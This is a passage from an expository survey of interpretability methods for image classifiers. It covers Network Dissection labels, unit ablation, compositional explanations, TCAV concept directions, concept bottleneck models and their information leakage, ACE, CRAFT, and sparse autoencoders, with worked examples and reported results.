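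Low scores partly reflect how coarse the activation maps are. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a unit in VGG-16 that scored 0.09 for "airplane". They used its highest response in each image to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998. The balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections, was 85.6%. So a unit may detect airplanes fairly well even if it outlines them poorly. Like the cat unit, it would still give mostly false alarms, because so few ImageNet pictures show airplanes.

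Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The cut-off of 0.04 therefore seems acceptable for comparing networks. The label alone is not enough to describe a single unit, however, because it omits the score. The best dog unit they found in a ResNet scored 0.216 and the best house unit in VGG-16 scored 0.070, yet both count equally as detectors.

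A unit's label can also depend on the choice to use only the top 0.5% of responses. In the longer journal version of the study, Zhou and colleagues varied this share. When they included weaker responses, the best label for one unit changed from "painting" to "brown", and for another from "horse" to "brown". The labels therefore describe only a unit's strongest responses.

In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the method labels one unit "cat", but people who looked at the unit's top images called it "animal faces". The method keeps only the best-scoring word even if several concepts pass the cut-off, so the label "cat" doesn't show whether "dog" scored almost as high.

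### Checking the labels with people

Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. The workers saw the 15 image regions that activated a unit most and answered whether a given phrase described most of them. The phrase was either the method's label or a description that people had written for the earlier study of object detectors, and the workers did not know which. The comparison covers only interpretable units, those whose human description other workers had accepted.

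| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human description fits | Automatic label fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are clearly worse than human ones, but most of those in the fifth layer are usable. The 71% excludes the 62 units for which people had no good description either. Workers accepted the labels of roughly 138 of all 256 units in the layer, or about 54%.

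Labels for the first layer do badly because Broden has few words for simple patterns of colour and texture. Even in the fifth layer, workers accepted only 39% of the labels for texture units, against 75% for object units. The check also has the same weakness as the labels, since both rely on a unit's strongest responses.

### Counting detectors

Bau and colleagues summarised each layer by the number of different concepts it had detectors for. By this count, ResNet came first, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

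Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count tends to favour large layers. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in the ResNet they tested and 256 in AlexNet, so the ResNet has many more chances to match a concept. When they divided the number of detectors by the number of units, VGG-16 came first.

They also tracked individual units during training. One unit in a scene network first detected roads and later airplanes. When they retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and only 54% of the units in the last convolutional layer kept the same concept. A label therefore applies to one trained copy of a network and may be wrong after further training.

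### Whether single units are special

All this assumes that a single unit is a sensible thing to label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had argued that it is not. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, they compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units in a layer. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. They concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. If they were right, a label for a unit would be no more informative than a label for an arbitrary mixture of units.

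Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. A rotation replaces the units with an equal number of weighted sums and keeps all the information. Take two units, one for cats and one for cars, and rotate them by 45 degrees. The first new unit is then 0.71 x (cat unit - car unit) and the second is 0.71 x (cat unit + car unit):

```
                  cat unit   car unit     new unit 1   new unit 2
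photo of a cat       10          0            7.1          7.1
photo of a car        0         10           -7.1          7.1
```

The second new unit gives the same value for cats and cars, but no information is lost, because adding the two new values and multiplying by 0.71 recovers the cat unit's value. The next layer could include this calculation in its own, so the network could classify images exactly as before.

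If labels fit random directions as well as they fit units, the number of detectors should stay about the same after a rotation. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, randomly rotating all 256 units reduced the number of different detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on this kind of network and on one trained on ImageNet, and the number fell for both. When they retrained the upper layers, accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with unrotated ones, so the rotated layer was about as useful to the network but much harder to label.

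This is strong evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' claim that units are no different from random directions. Zhou and colleagues' examples also suggest why Szegedy and colleagues missed the difference. For one random mixture of units, the top images consistently showed heads, but the overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than for the best head unit. The top few images are a poor test because they will have something in common for almost any direction.

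The rotation test compares units only with random directions, so it does not show that units are the best directions to label. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes polysemantic units as one of the main reasons researchers came to prefer combinations of units. How well units match concepts also depends on training. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's responses during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while slightly raising its accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its layers more easily. On the project's website, they are more cautious than in the paper, calling interpretable units "just a hint" that networks may not be completely opaque.

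### Removing units

Even a label that fits a unit well does not show whether the network uses that unit. Le and colleagues left this question open for their cat unit. Researchers later used ablation to answer it.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for units that prefer one class. They measured the preference as

*class selectivity* = (*m* - *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

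where *m* is the unit's average response to its favourite class and *r* its average response to all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

Removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in the network's error after its removal was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was -0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase error less, though most of this effect came from the early layers. The researchers also found no advantage for selective units in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that did best on new images depended less on individual units. The researchers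 concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this result but argued that it hides the damage to particular classes. They removed a unit for beds from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over all 365 by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

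Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, and the largest drops were smaller. They also used a unit's overlap scores to predict which class would show the largest drop. Their predictions were right for 38.7% of units in networks they had not used to fit the prediction, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. This is better evidence for the labels than the individual examples, because it links what a unit responds to with what the network uses it for.

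Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scenes. To avoid selecting units by luck, they ranked them by their effect on training photographs and measured accuracy on other photographs. The middle column of the table gives the balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%:

| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resorts | All scenes |
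|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units are thus nearly enough to recognise a ski resort, and the network can hardly do so without them. Results for the other classes were similar. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6%.

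The four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers chose these units by how much damage removing them caused, without using the labels, so the match is a test of the labels. This result covers only one class, but they also found that units important to many classes tended to have higher overlap scores. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, these four units responded less strongly and units for beds and sofas responded more strongly.

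*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating a single unit can be misleading if other units do the same job. Removing groups of units helps with this. Setting a unit to zero may also put the network in a state that no photograph produces, a problem similar to covering part of an image with a grey square. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average response did more damage than fixing it at zero, so the measured importance of a unit depends on what replaces its response.

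Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and the networks worked about as well without that selectivity, sometimes better. The paper concludes that studying selective units may be a "red herring". That seems too strong, because even if training can produce a network that works without a snow unit, a network that has developed one can still depend on it, and explaining that network requires knowing about the units it has.

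### Combining concepts

A label such as "cat" is often too narrow, as it is for the unit that responds to animal faces. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

Return to the unit whose regions cover 1,000 pixels, of which 300 show cats, and suppose another 300 show dogs. Cats and dogs cover 5,000 pixels each, and 4,000 of these 10,000 pixels are white and outside the unit's regions. No other cat or dog pixels are white. The scores are:

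| Label | Overlap | Union | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 300 | 5,700 | 0.053 |
| cat OR dog | 600 | 10,400 | 0.058 |
| (cat OR dog) AND NOT white | 600 | 6,400 | 0.094 |

Adding "dog" doubles the overlap but nearly doubles the union as well, so the score hardly rises. Excluding white animals helps more.

Trying every formula would take too long, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every possible further concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes. The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

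Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula with three concepts scored 0.12, and one with ten scored 0.17. The longest formula includes pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excludes football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general, so the label "bullring" is quite misleading.

Mu and Andreas read the formulas for a random sample of 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic. Single-word labels would have hidden this, because a polysemantic unit would get a name like any other. However, somebody has to decide whether the concepts in a formula belong together. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the connection is easy to miss.

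Longer formulas are also more likely to fit accidents of the dataset. A search allowed up to ten concepts can still choose a shorter formula, so a higher score is partly to be expected. In the example above, "NOT white" might mean that the unit really ignores white animals, or only that the white animals in the dataset happen to be photographed from behind. Mu and Andreas found little improvement beyond ten concepts, and a ten-concept formula is already hard to read. Three concepts are probably a better compromise for most users.

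Later work has addressed two weaknesses of these formulas. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the formulas cover only a unit's highest activations. They divide the activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each, which might show that a unit responds strongly to cats and moderately to anything brown. The second weakness is that beam search can miss the best formula if none of its shorter parts scores well enough to stay among the top ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a way to find the best formula without checking every one, which would take 2.8 x 10^14 operations in Mu and Andreas's setting.

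### Concepts missing from the list

A formula can only combine words on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a low score if it matches a concept that Broden lacks, however clear its behaviour is to a person. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. They add that a unit for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may also fail to qualify because it covers too little of the nearest available concept, "chair". A low score may therefore mean that the unit responds to nothing in particular, or that the list lacks the right word. The unit for vertical rails could be identified because the list happened to include enough objects with rails for a person to guess what they had in common.

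In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues lengthened the list and replaced outlines drawn by people with those of a second network, which marks 1,825 concepts in any photograph. They could then use new images, including ones from the training set of the network being studied. But the second network makes many mistakes. Its average overlap score is 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a unit that responded perfectly to cats might get a low score because the second network had outlined the cats badly.

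Network Dissection and its compositional extension both need images with marked regions. *CoSy* (2024) notes that this makes them suitable mainly for convolutional units, whose activation maps can be compared with the regions position by position. Descriptions in free language remove the need for a fixed list, but they are harder to score because nobody has marked in advance where each description applies.

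## Testing for concepts as directions

A network can recognise cats reliably even if no single unit does. A weighted sum of units can recognise them instead, as in the first section's example of fur and pointed ears, and the weights form a concept direction. Researchers can look for a direction for any concept they can illustrate with pictures. However, several directions may separate the same pictures equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about the network.

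### How many units a concept needs

A layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts to recognise. For example, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, while the Broden collection names 1,197 concepts. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) therefore expected most concepts to be spread over several units, and measured how much better a combination of units performs than the best single unit.

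For each concept, they learned one weight per unit. They marked the concept's pixels by adding up, at each position, the weights of all units whose response there was among the unit's strongest 0.5%, the same cut-off as in Network Dissection. They used a weighted sum of the units' average activations to decide whether a photograph contained the concept. They then scored the weighted combination and the best single unit on photographs they had not used for fitting.

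In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of concepts at marking the concept's pixels, and for 88% at recognising photographs that contain it. The exceptions are weak evidence for single units, because a combination can always match the best unit by setting every other weight to zero. When it does worse, the fitting has gone wrong. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse at recognising photographs, 103 had at most 20 training pictures.

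Most concepts needed only some of the layer's units. Recognition stopped improving at about 50 units for most categories and at about 15 for scenes. Marking pixels worked best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many units were also used for several concepts, such as one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The rotation test showed that units match concepts better than random directions do. These results are compatible with that finding because Fong and Vedaldi fitted their directions to the concepts.

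Their results also show that the same word can have different directions in the same layer, depending on the task used to fit the weights. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" among the directions for marking pixels, but "muzzle" and "paw" among those for recognising photographs.

### TCAV step by step

A direction for stripes shows that a layer contains information about stripes, but not that the network uses it to recognise zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of this, which they call Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV:

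1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations of one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a class, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. Multiply it by the vector, entry by entry, and add up the products.
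5. Report the share of photographs for which this sum is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units. Striped pictures give average responses of 4 and 5, and random pictures give 1 and 1. If both groups spread equally in all directions, the best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the averages. That line runs in the direction (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1.

For one photograph of a zebra, the gradient of the zebra score is (1, -2). Its dot product with the "striped" direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 x 1 + 0.8 x (-2) = -1.0. Moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would therefore lower the zebra score, so this photograph counts as a "no". For another photograph, the gradient is (2, 1) and the dot product is 2.0, so it counts as a "yes". If 45 of 50 photographs count as "yes", the TCAV score is 0.9.

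The score uses only the signs of the sums, so fifty sums of 0.001 give the same score, 1, as fifty sums of 100. A high score therefore shows that the concept pushes the class score in a consistent direction, but not how strongly. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size of the sums.

A high score can easily arise by chance. The gradients for photographs of one class may be very similar, and if they were all (1, -2), any direction would score either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time. The scores for a meaningless concept should scatter around 0.5, so the researchers keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5.

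This check removed a misleading result for zebras, where the concept "dotted" had a high score in one layer of GoogLeNet. But with 500 runs, even a trivial difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is 4.5 standard errors above 0.5. Only the random pictures change between runs, so the check doesn't test whether other pictures of stripes would have given a different direction.

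### Zebras, captions and eye scans

In GoogLeNet and Inception V3, TCAV showed that "striped" was important for classifying zebras, "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. It also showed that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not among the networks' labels. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tried. That result agrees with DeepDream images of dumbbells, which had arms attached.

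These results are plausible, but nobody knew the right answers in advance. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were always right in one set of pictures, while in the others each caption had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random word, which made it less reliable. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each had learned to use the caption or the rest of the picture.

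All four networks still recognised cabs well, and TCAV gave the cab pictures a high score. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the pictures rose as the captions became less reliable. People who saw saliency maps for such networks identified the more important clue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

This is the best evidence for TCAV in the paper, though it covers only two classes and the measure used for comparison is approximate. A network that used both clues equally might also do well without captions.

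The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 from photographs of the retina. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that points to a more severe grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight for grade 1. The match between the score and the network's typical mistake is encouraging, but the researchers consulted only one doctor and did not test whether her correction would help.

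### What a direction depends on

The person who runs TCAV chooses the example pictures for each concept, and this choice can greatly change the resulting direction. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed directions for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with pictures from the ADE20K collection and once with pictures from Pascal. With both sets of directions, pictures with the concept usually scored higher than pictures without it, in an average of 92% of pairs for ADE20K and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of less than 0.1.

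Two researchers can get opposite results for the same concept if they use different example pictures. In a layer with one unit for fur and another for sofas, a classifier trained to separate cats on sofas from random pictures of furry animals outdoors can use the direction (0, 1). One trained to separate cats outdoors from random pictures of furniture can use (1, 0). For a photograph where the class score has the gradient (2, -1), the first direction gives -1 and the second gives 2, so one researcher would report that "cat" lowers the score and the other that it raises it.

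Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions rather than the TCAV scores, which may agree better. They suspect that the directions differ because the collections have different contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. They advise using pictures that resemble the network's training set, which is sensible but difficult because few collections have labels for concepts.

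Correlated concepts cause a similar problem. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the example pictures showed people in suits. A high score for "CEO" might therefore be due to suits. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) also lists such confounding as a weakness of TCAV.

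As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose a relative direction, found by training the classifier to separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones instead of from random pictures. Features that all three textures share then no longer help the classifier. But if only the striped pictures contain grass, the direction will still partly represent grass. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating two versions of a picture, with and without the concept, and comparing the network's outputs. That would be a more direct test, provided the generator changes nothing else.

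TCAV scores also vary between layers. In Kim and colleagues' results, textures such as stripes influenced the score in earlier layers, while the link between ping-pong balls and one racial group became stronger in layers closer to the output. They interpret such differences as evidence of where the network forms a concept. Their linear classifiers support this interpretation, since they were accurate for colours in every layer and became more accurate for objects in later layers.

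Scores also differ between layers for a purely mathematical reason. If only the final weighted sum follows a layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph. Each direction then scores exactly 0 or 1, so the score can't measure how consistent the concept's effect is. It seems best to report every layer, because anyone who reports only one can choose the most convenient result.

Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network can detect toilets at least as well as bathrooms. They measured this with normalised average precision, a score between 0% and 100% that corrects for how common each concept is:

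| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

In one type of explanation for the bathroom class, the five most important concepts (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were all harder to detect than the class itself. If the network can hardly detect a screen door, it probably recognises bathrooms from other features, and screen doors merely tend to appear in the same photographs.

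The comparison is somewhat unfair because the scene classes had a whole network trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. A poorly detected concept can also be a useful clue when combined with many others. Still, a concept that cannot be detected from a layer's activations should not appear in an explanation of that layer. Checking this takes almost no extra work, since TCAV already trains the necessary classifier.

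### Building the concepts into the network

One can train a network to use the right concepts instead of hoping that a finished network has learned them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave one layer a single unit per concept and trained each unit to predict its concept. The later layers receive only these values, which a user can read and correct.

Suppose a cat score is 1 x *fur* + 3 x *whiskers* - 2 x *floppy ears*, and the network predicts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 for these concepts in a photograph. The score is 0.9 + 0.6 - 1.6 = -0.1. A user who can see the whiskers can correct the 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 2.3. TCAV doesn't allow a comparable correction, because changing the activations along one concept's direction may change other concepts too.

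Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages. Independent training teaches the second stage with the true concept values, while sequential training uses the values that the finished first stage predicts. Joint training teaches both stages at once and minimises

*error on the label* + λ x *error on the concepts*

They used 36,369 X-rays of knees with 10 medical concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray errors in the table are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3:

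| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck does not increase error on the X-rays, but on the birds even the jointly trained model has an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. The last figure in the table comes from linear classifiers like those in TCAV, trained on the ordinary network's activations. They made nearly three times as many mistakes about the attributes as the bottleneck models did, so an ordinary network does not necessarily contain a good direction for every concept that experts use.

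Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, and a real radiologist would make some mistakes. But in a jointly trained network with a small λ, which put little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error.

Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and another during the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. An attribute such as a red wing occurs in several species, and therefore on several backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting it.

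### Information that leaks through

All this assumes that the unit for whiskers carries information only about whiskers. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this assumption on the X-rays using bottlenecks with only one concept. For the tenth concept, predicting the grade from its true value gave an error of 0.80. The jointly trained bottleneck had an error of 0.44 with that concept alone, close to its 0.42 with all ten. Its single unit must therefore have carried a lot of information about the grade that the concept does not contain.

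This is possible because a concept is usually yes-or-no or has a few levels, while a unit can output any number. If the "whiskers" unit gives 0.99 for cats and 0.90 for otters, both values mean "yes", but the second stage can still use the difference to tell the animals apart. Later papers call this leakage.

Independent training avoided most of the leakage in Margeloiu and colleagues' test, with an error of 0.79 for the tenth concept. Sequential training seemed to avoid almost as much, with an error of 0.75, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage there too in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a first stage to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using only pictures of other digits. A second stage then used the two resulting probabilities to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Because none of the pictures showed a 4 or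 a 5, the second stage should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

Probabilities can leak information because they also reflect how far a picture is from the classifier's boundary. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a slightly higher probability of "4" is a clue that the digit is odd. This is a stronger result than leakage under joint training because the first stage had learned nothing about odd and even numbers.

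Rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 removes such differences. Ten rounded values allow only 1,024 combinations, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can carry more information about the pictures than one might expect. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc fix and notes that newer models that give each concept a list of numbers tend to leak more. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), leakage hides a model's reasoning from its overseers, and how much it hides depends on how much information leaks.

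Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless information about scales gets through some other way. He calls leakage benign if a user can still improve the predictions by correcting concepts, and proposes training models to give the right label when all the concepts have their true values. He adds that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if the list is incomplete.

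The first part of this reply is convincing as an argument about accuracy, but the last part seems doubtful. If the second stage receives only yes-or-no values and the user sees all of them, those values completely determine the prediction, even when it is wrong. A leaky model may be better for a radiologist who wants the right grade, but an auditor who wants to know why the model gave that grade has more reason to choose one that doesn't leak.

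### Concepts without names

Incomplete lists are a problem for TCAV too, because it can only test concepts that someone thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which takes its concepts from the photographs of a class. ACE cuts each photograph into segments, runs the segments through the network, and groups those with similar activations. Each group then provides the example pictures for a TCAV score.

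*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive program built on ACE, uses 50 photographs per class by default and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into 10 groups. ACE discards segments that differ too much from the rest of their group. For example, nearly every photograph of a police van contains asphalt, so the asphalt segments form a group, but ACE discards a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph.

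ACE needs a new direction for every group, so speed matters. *FastCAV* (2025) computes the directions faster than the usual classifiers and reports similar explanations with both TCAV and ACE. But ACE still has the weakness of all covering methods, because a segment cut out of its photograph is unlike anything in the training set. ACE also puts each segment into only one group, even if the segment shows both fur and carpet.

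*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead writes each patch's activations as a weighted sum of concept directions. Suppose a layer has three units, and two concepts have the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A patch with the activations (4, 3, 3) is exactly twice the first concept plus the second. The method looks for a small set of directions that can be added in this way, without subtracting any, to approximate the activations of every patch. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that this requires activations that are never negative, as in every layer that ends in a ReLU.

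CRAFT can also split a concept into sub-concepts. It can draw a heat map for each concept, which shows what the network detected and where. In Fel and colleagues' example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map showed only a region. CRAFT identified two concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people who clear snow often wear ski pants.

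If it is true, this is a much better explanation than a bright patch. But people chose the names by looking at the patches, and an explanation that fits so well is easy to accept without testing it. Covering the astronaut's trousers with several different fills in turn would show whether they affect the label.

### Sparse autoencoders

The current version of the idea uses a large dictionary of concepts for a whole layer instead of a few concepts for one class. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) say the main drawback of methods like TCAV is the need for labelled data and a separate classifier for each concept. They describe sparse autoencoders as an alternative that learns the directions without labels.

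The cat unit of 2012 also came from a sparse autoencoder, but that one learned from pixels. A modern one learns from the activations of an already trained network, which stays unchanged. The autoencoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one photograph. Each feature has a direction, and the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, should reproduce the original activations. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, as in 2012. The penalty here is λ times the sum of the feature values.

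In the explanation of superposition, one unit responded to terriers and cars, and the other to hounds and cars. A photograph of a car gives 5 for both. With one feature for each kind of dog, the autoencoder needs values of 5 and 5 to reproduce this, which add up to 10. With a third feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs only one value of about 7.1. The penalty therefore favours a separate feature for cars, although the layer has no unit for cars alone. The main attraction of the method is that it could turn polysemantic units into features with one meaning each.

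The same arithmetic shows how the method can go wrong. A photograph with both a terrier and a hound also gives 5 and 5, so it would activate the car feature. Correlated concepts cause another error. Suppose every cat in the training photographs lies on a sofa, with a response of 3 for the cat and 4 for the sofa. Two separate features incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) incurs a penalty of 5, so the autoencoder would merge the cat and the sofa. Someone looking at the merged feature's top-activating images might well name it "cat". Correlated concepts are therefore as much of a problem here as for TCAV, even though nobody has chosen any example pictures.

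The features also depend on settings unrelated to the network under study. If a feature should have the value *a* and its direction does not overlap with any other, the loss is lowest at *a* - λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of 5 shrinks to 4.5, and one of 0.4 disappears. A larger λ therefore removes weak concepts from the dictionary, and a longer list of features can split one concept into several. Training also starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can produce different features. Anyone relying on a feature should at least check that it reappears in a second run.

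Lin and colleagues conclude that methods developed for language models also work, with moderate adjustments, on models that process images and text. They also find that researchers have studied these models less than language models, and that applications such as editing a model's behaviour are less developed.

A sparse autoencoder makes it easy to test whether a classifier uses the car feature. A researcher can subtract the feature's contribution, 7.1 x (0.71, 0.71), from the activations, which reduces both units from 5 to 0, and run the remaining layers again. The change in the class score shows the effect of removing the whole feature, whereas TCAV measures only the effect of a tiny step. Someone still has to look at the photographs that activate the feature to name it.

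## What people can do with these explanations

A person who looks at a heat map or an optimised image may like it, get better at predicting what the network will do, or notice when the network is wrong. These outcomes don't always go together. Suppose a classifier relies on the sofa cushion to recognise a cat. Most people would still like a heat map that outlines the cat, but it would lead them to expect the classifier to recognise a cat on a lawn too, and it wouldn't help them understand why a dog on the same cushion gets the label "cat".

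*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the gain in prediction as

*explanation utility* = *share of correct predictions with the explanation* - *share without it*

and defines debugging utility in the same way, using the share of errors that people fix. Both definitions need a comparison with people who see no explanation, which some well-known experiments lack.

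### Guessing which photograph excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict a unit's response. Researchers had been publishing such images for about a decade. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a unit in Inception and nine that excite it very little, then chose which of two new photographs also excites it strongly. The examples were either photographs from ImageNet or images optimised with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

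The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with optimised images. Without examples, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming that they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with optimised images. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

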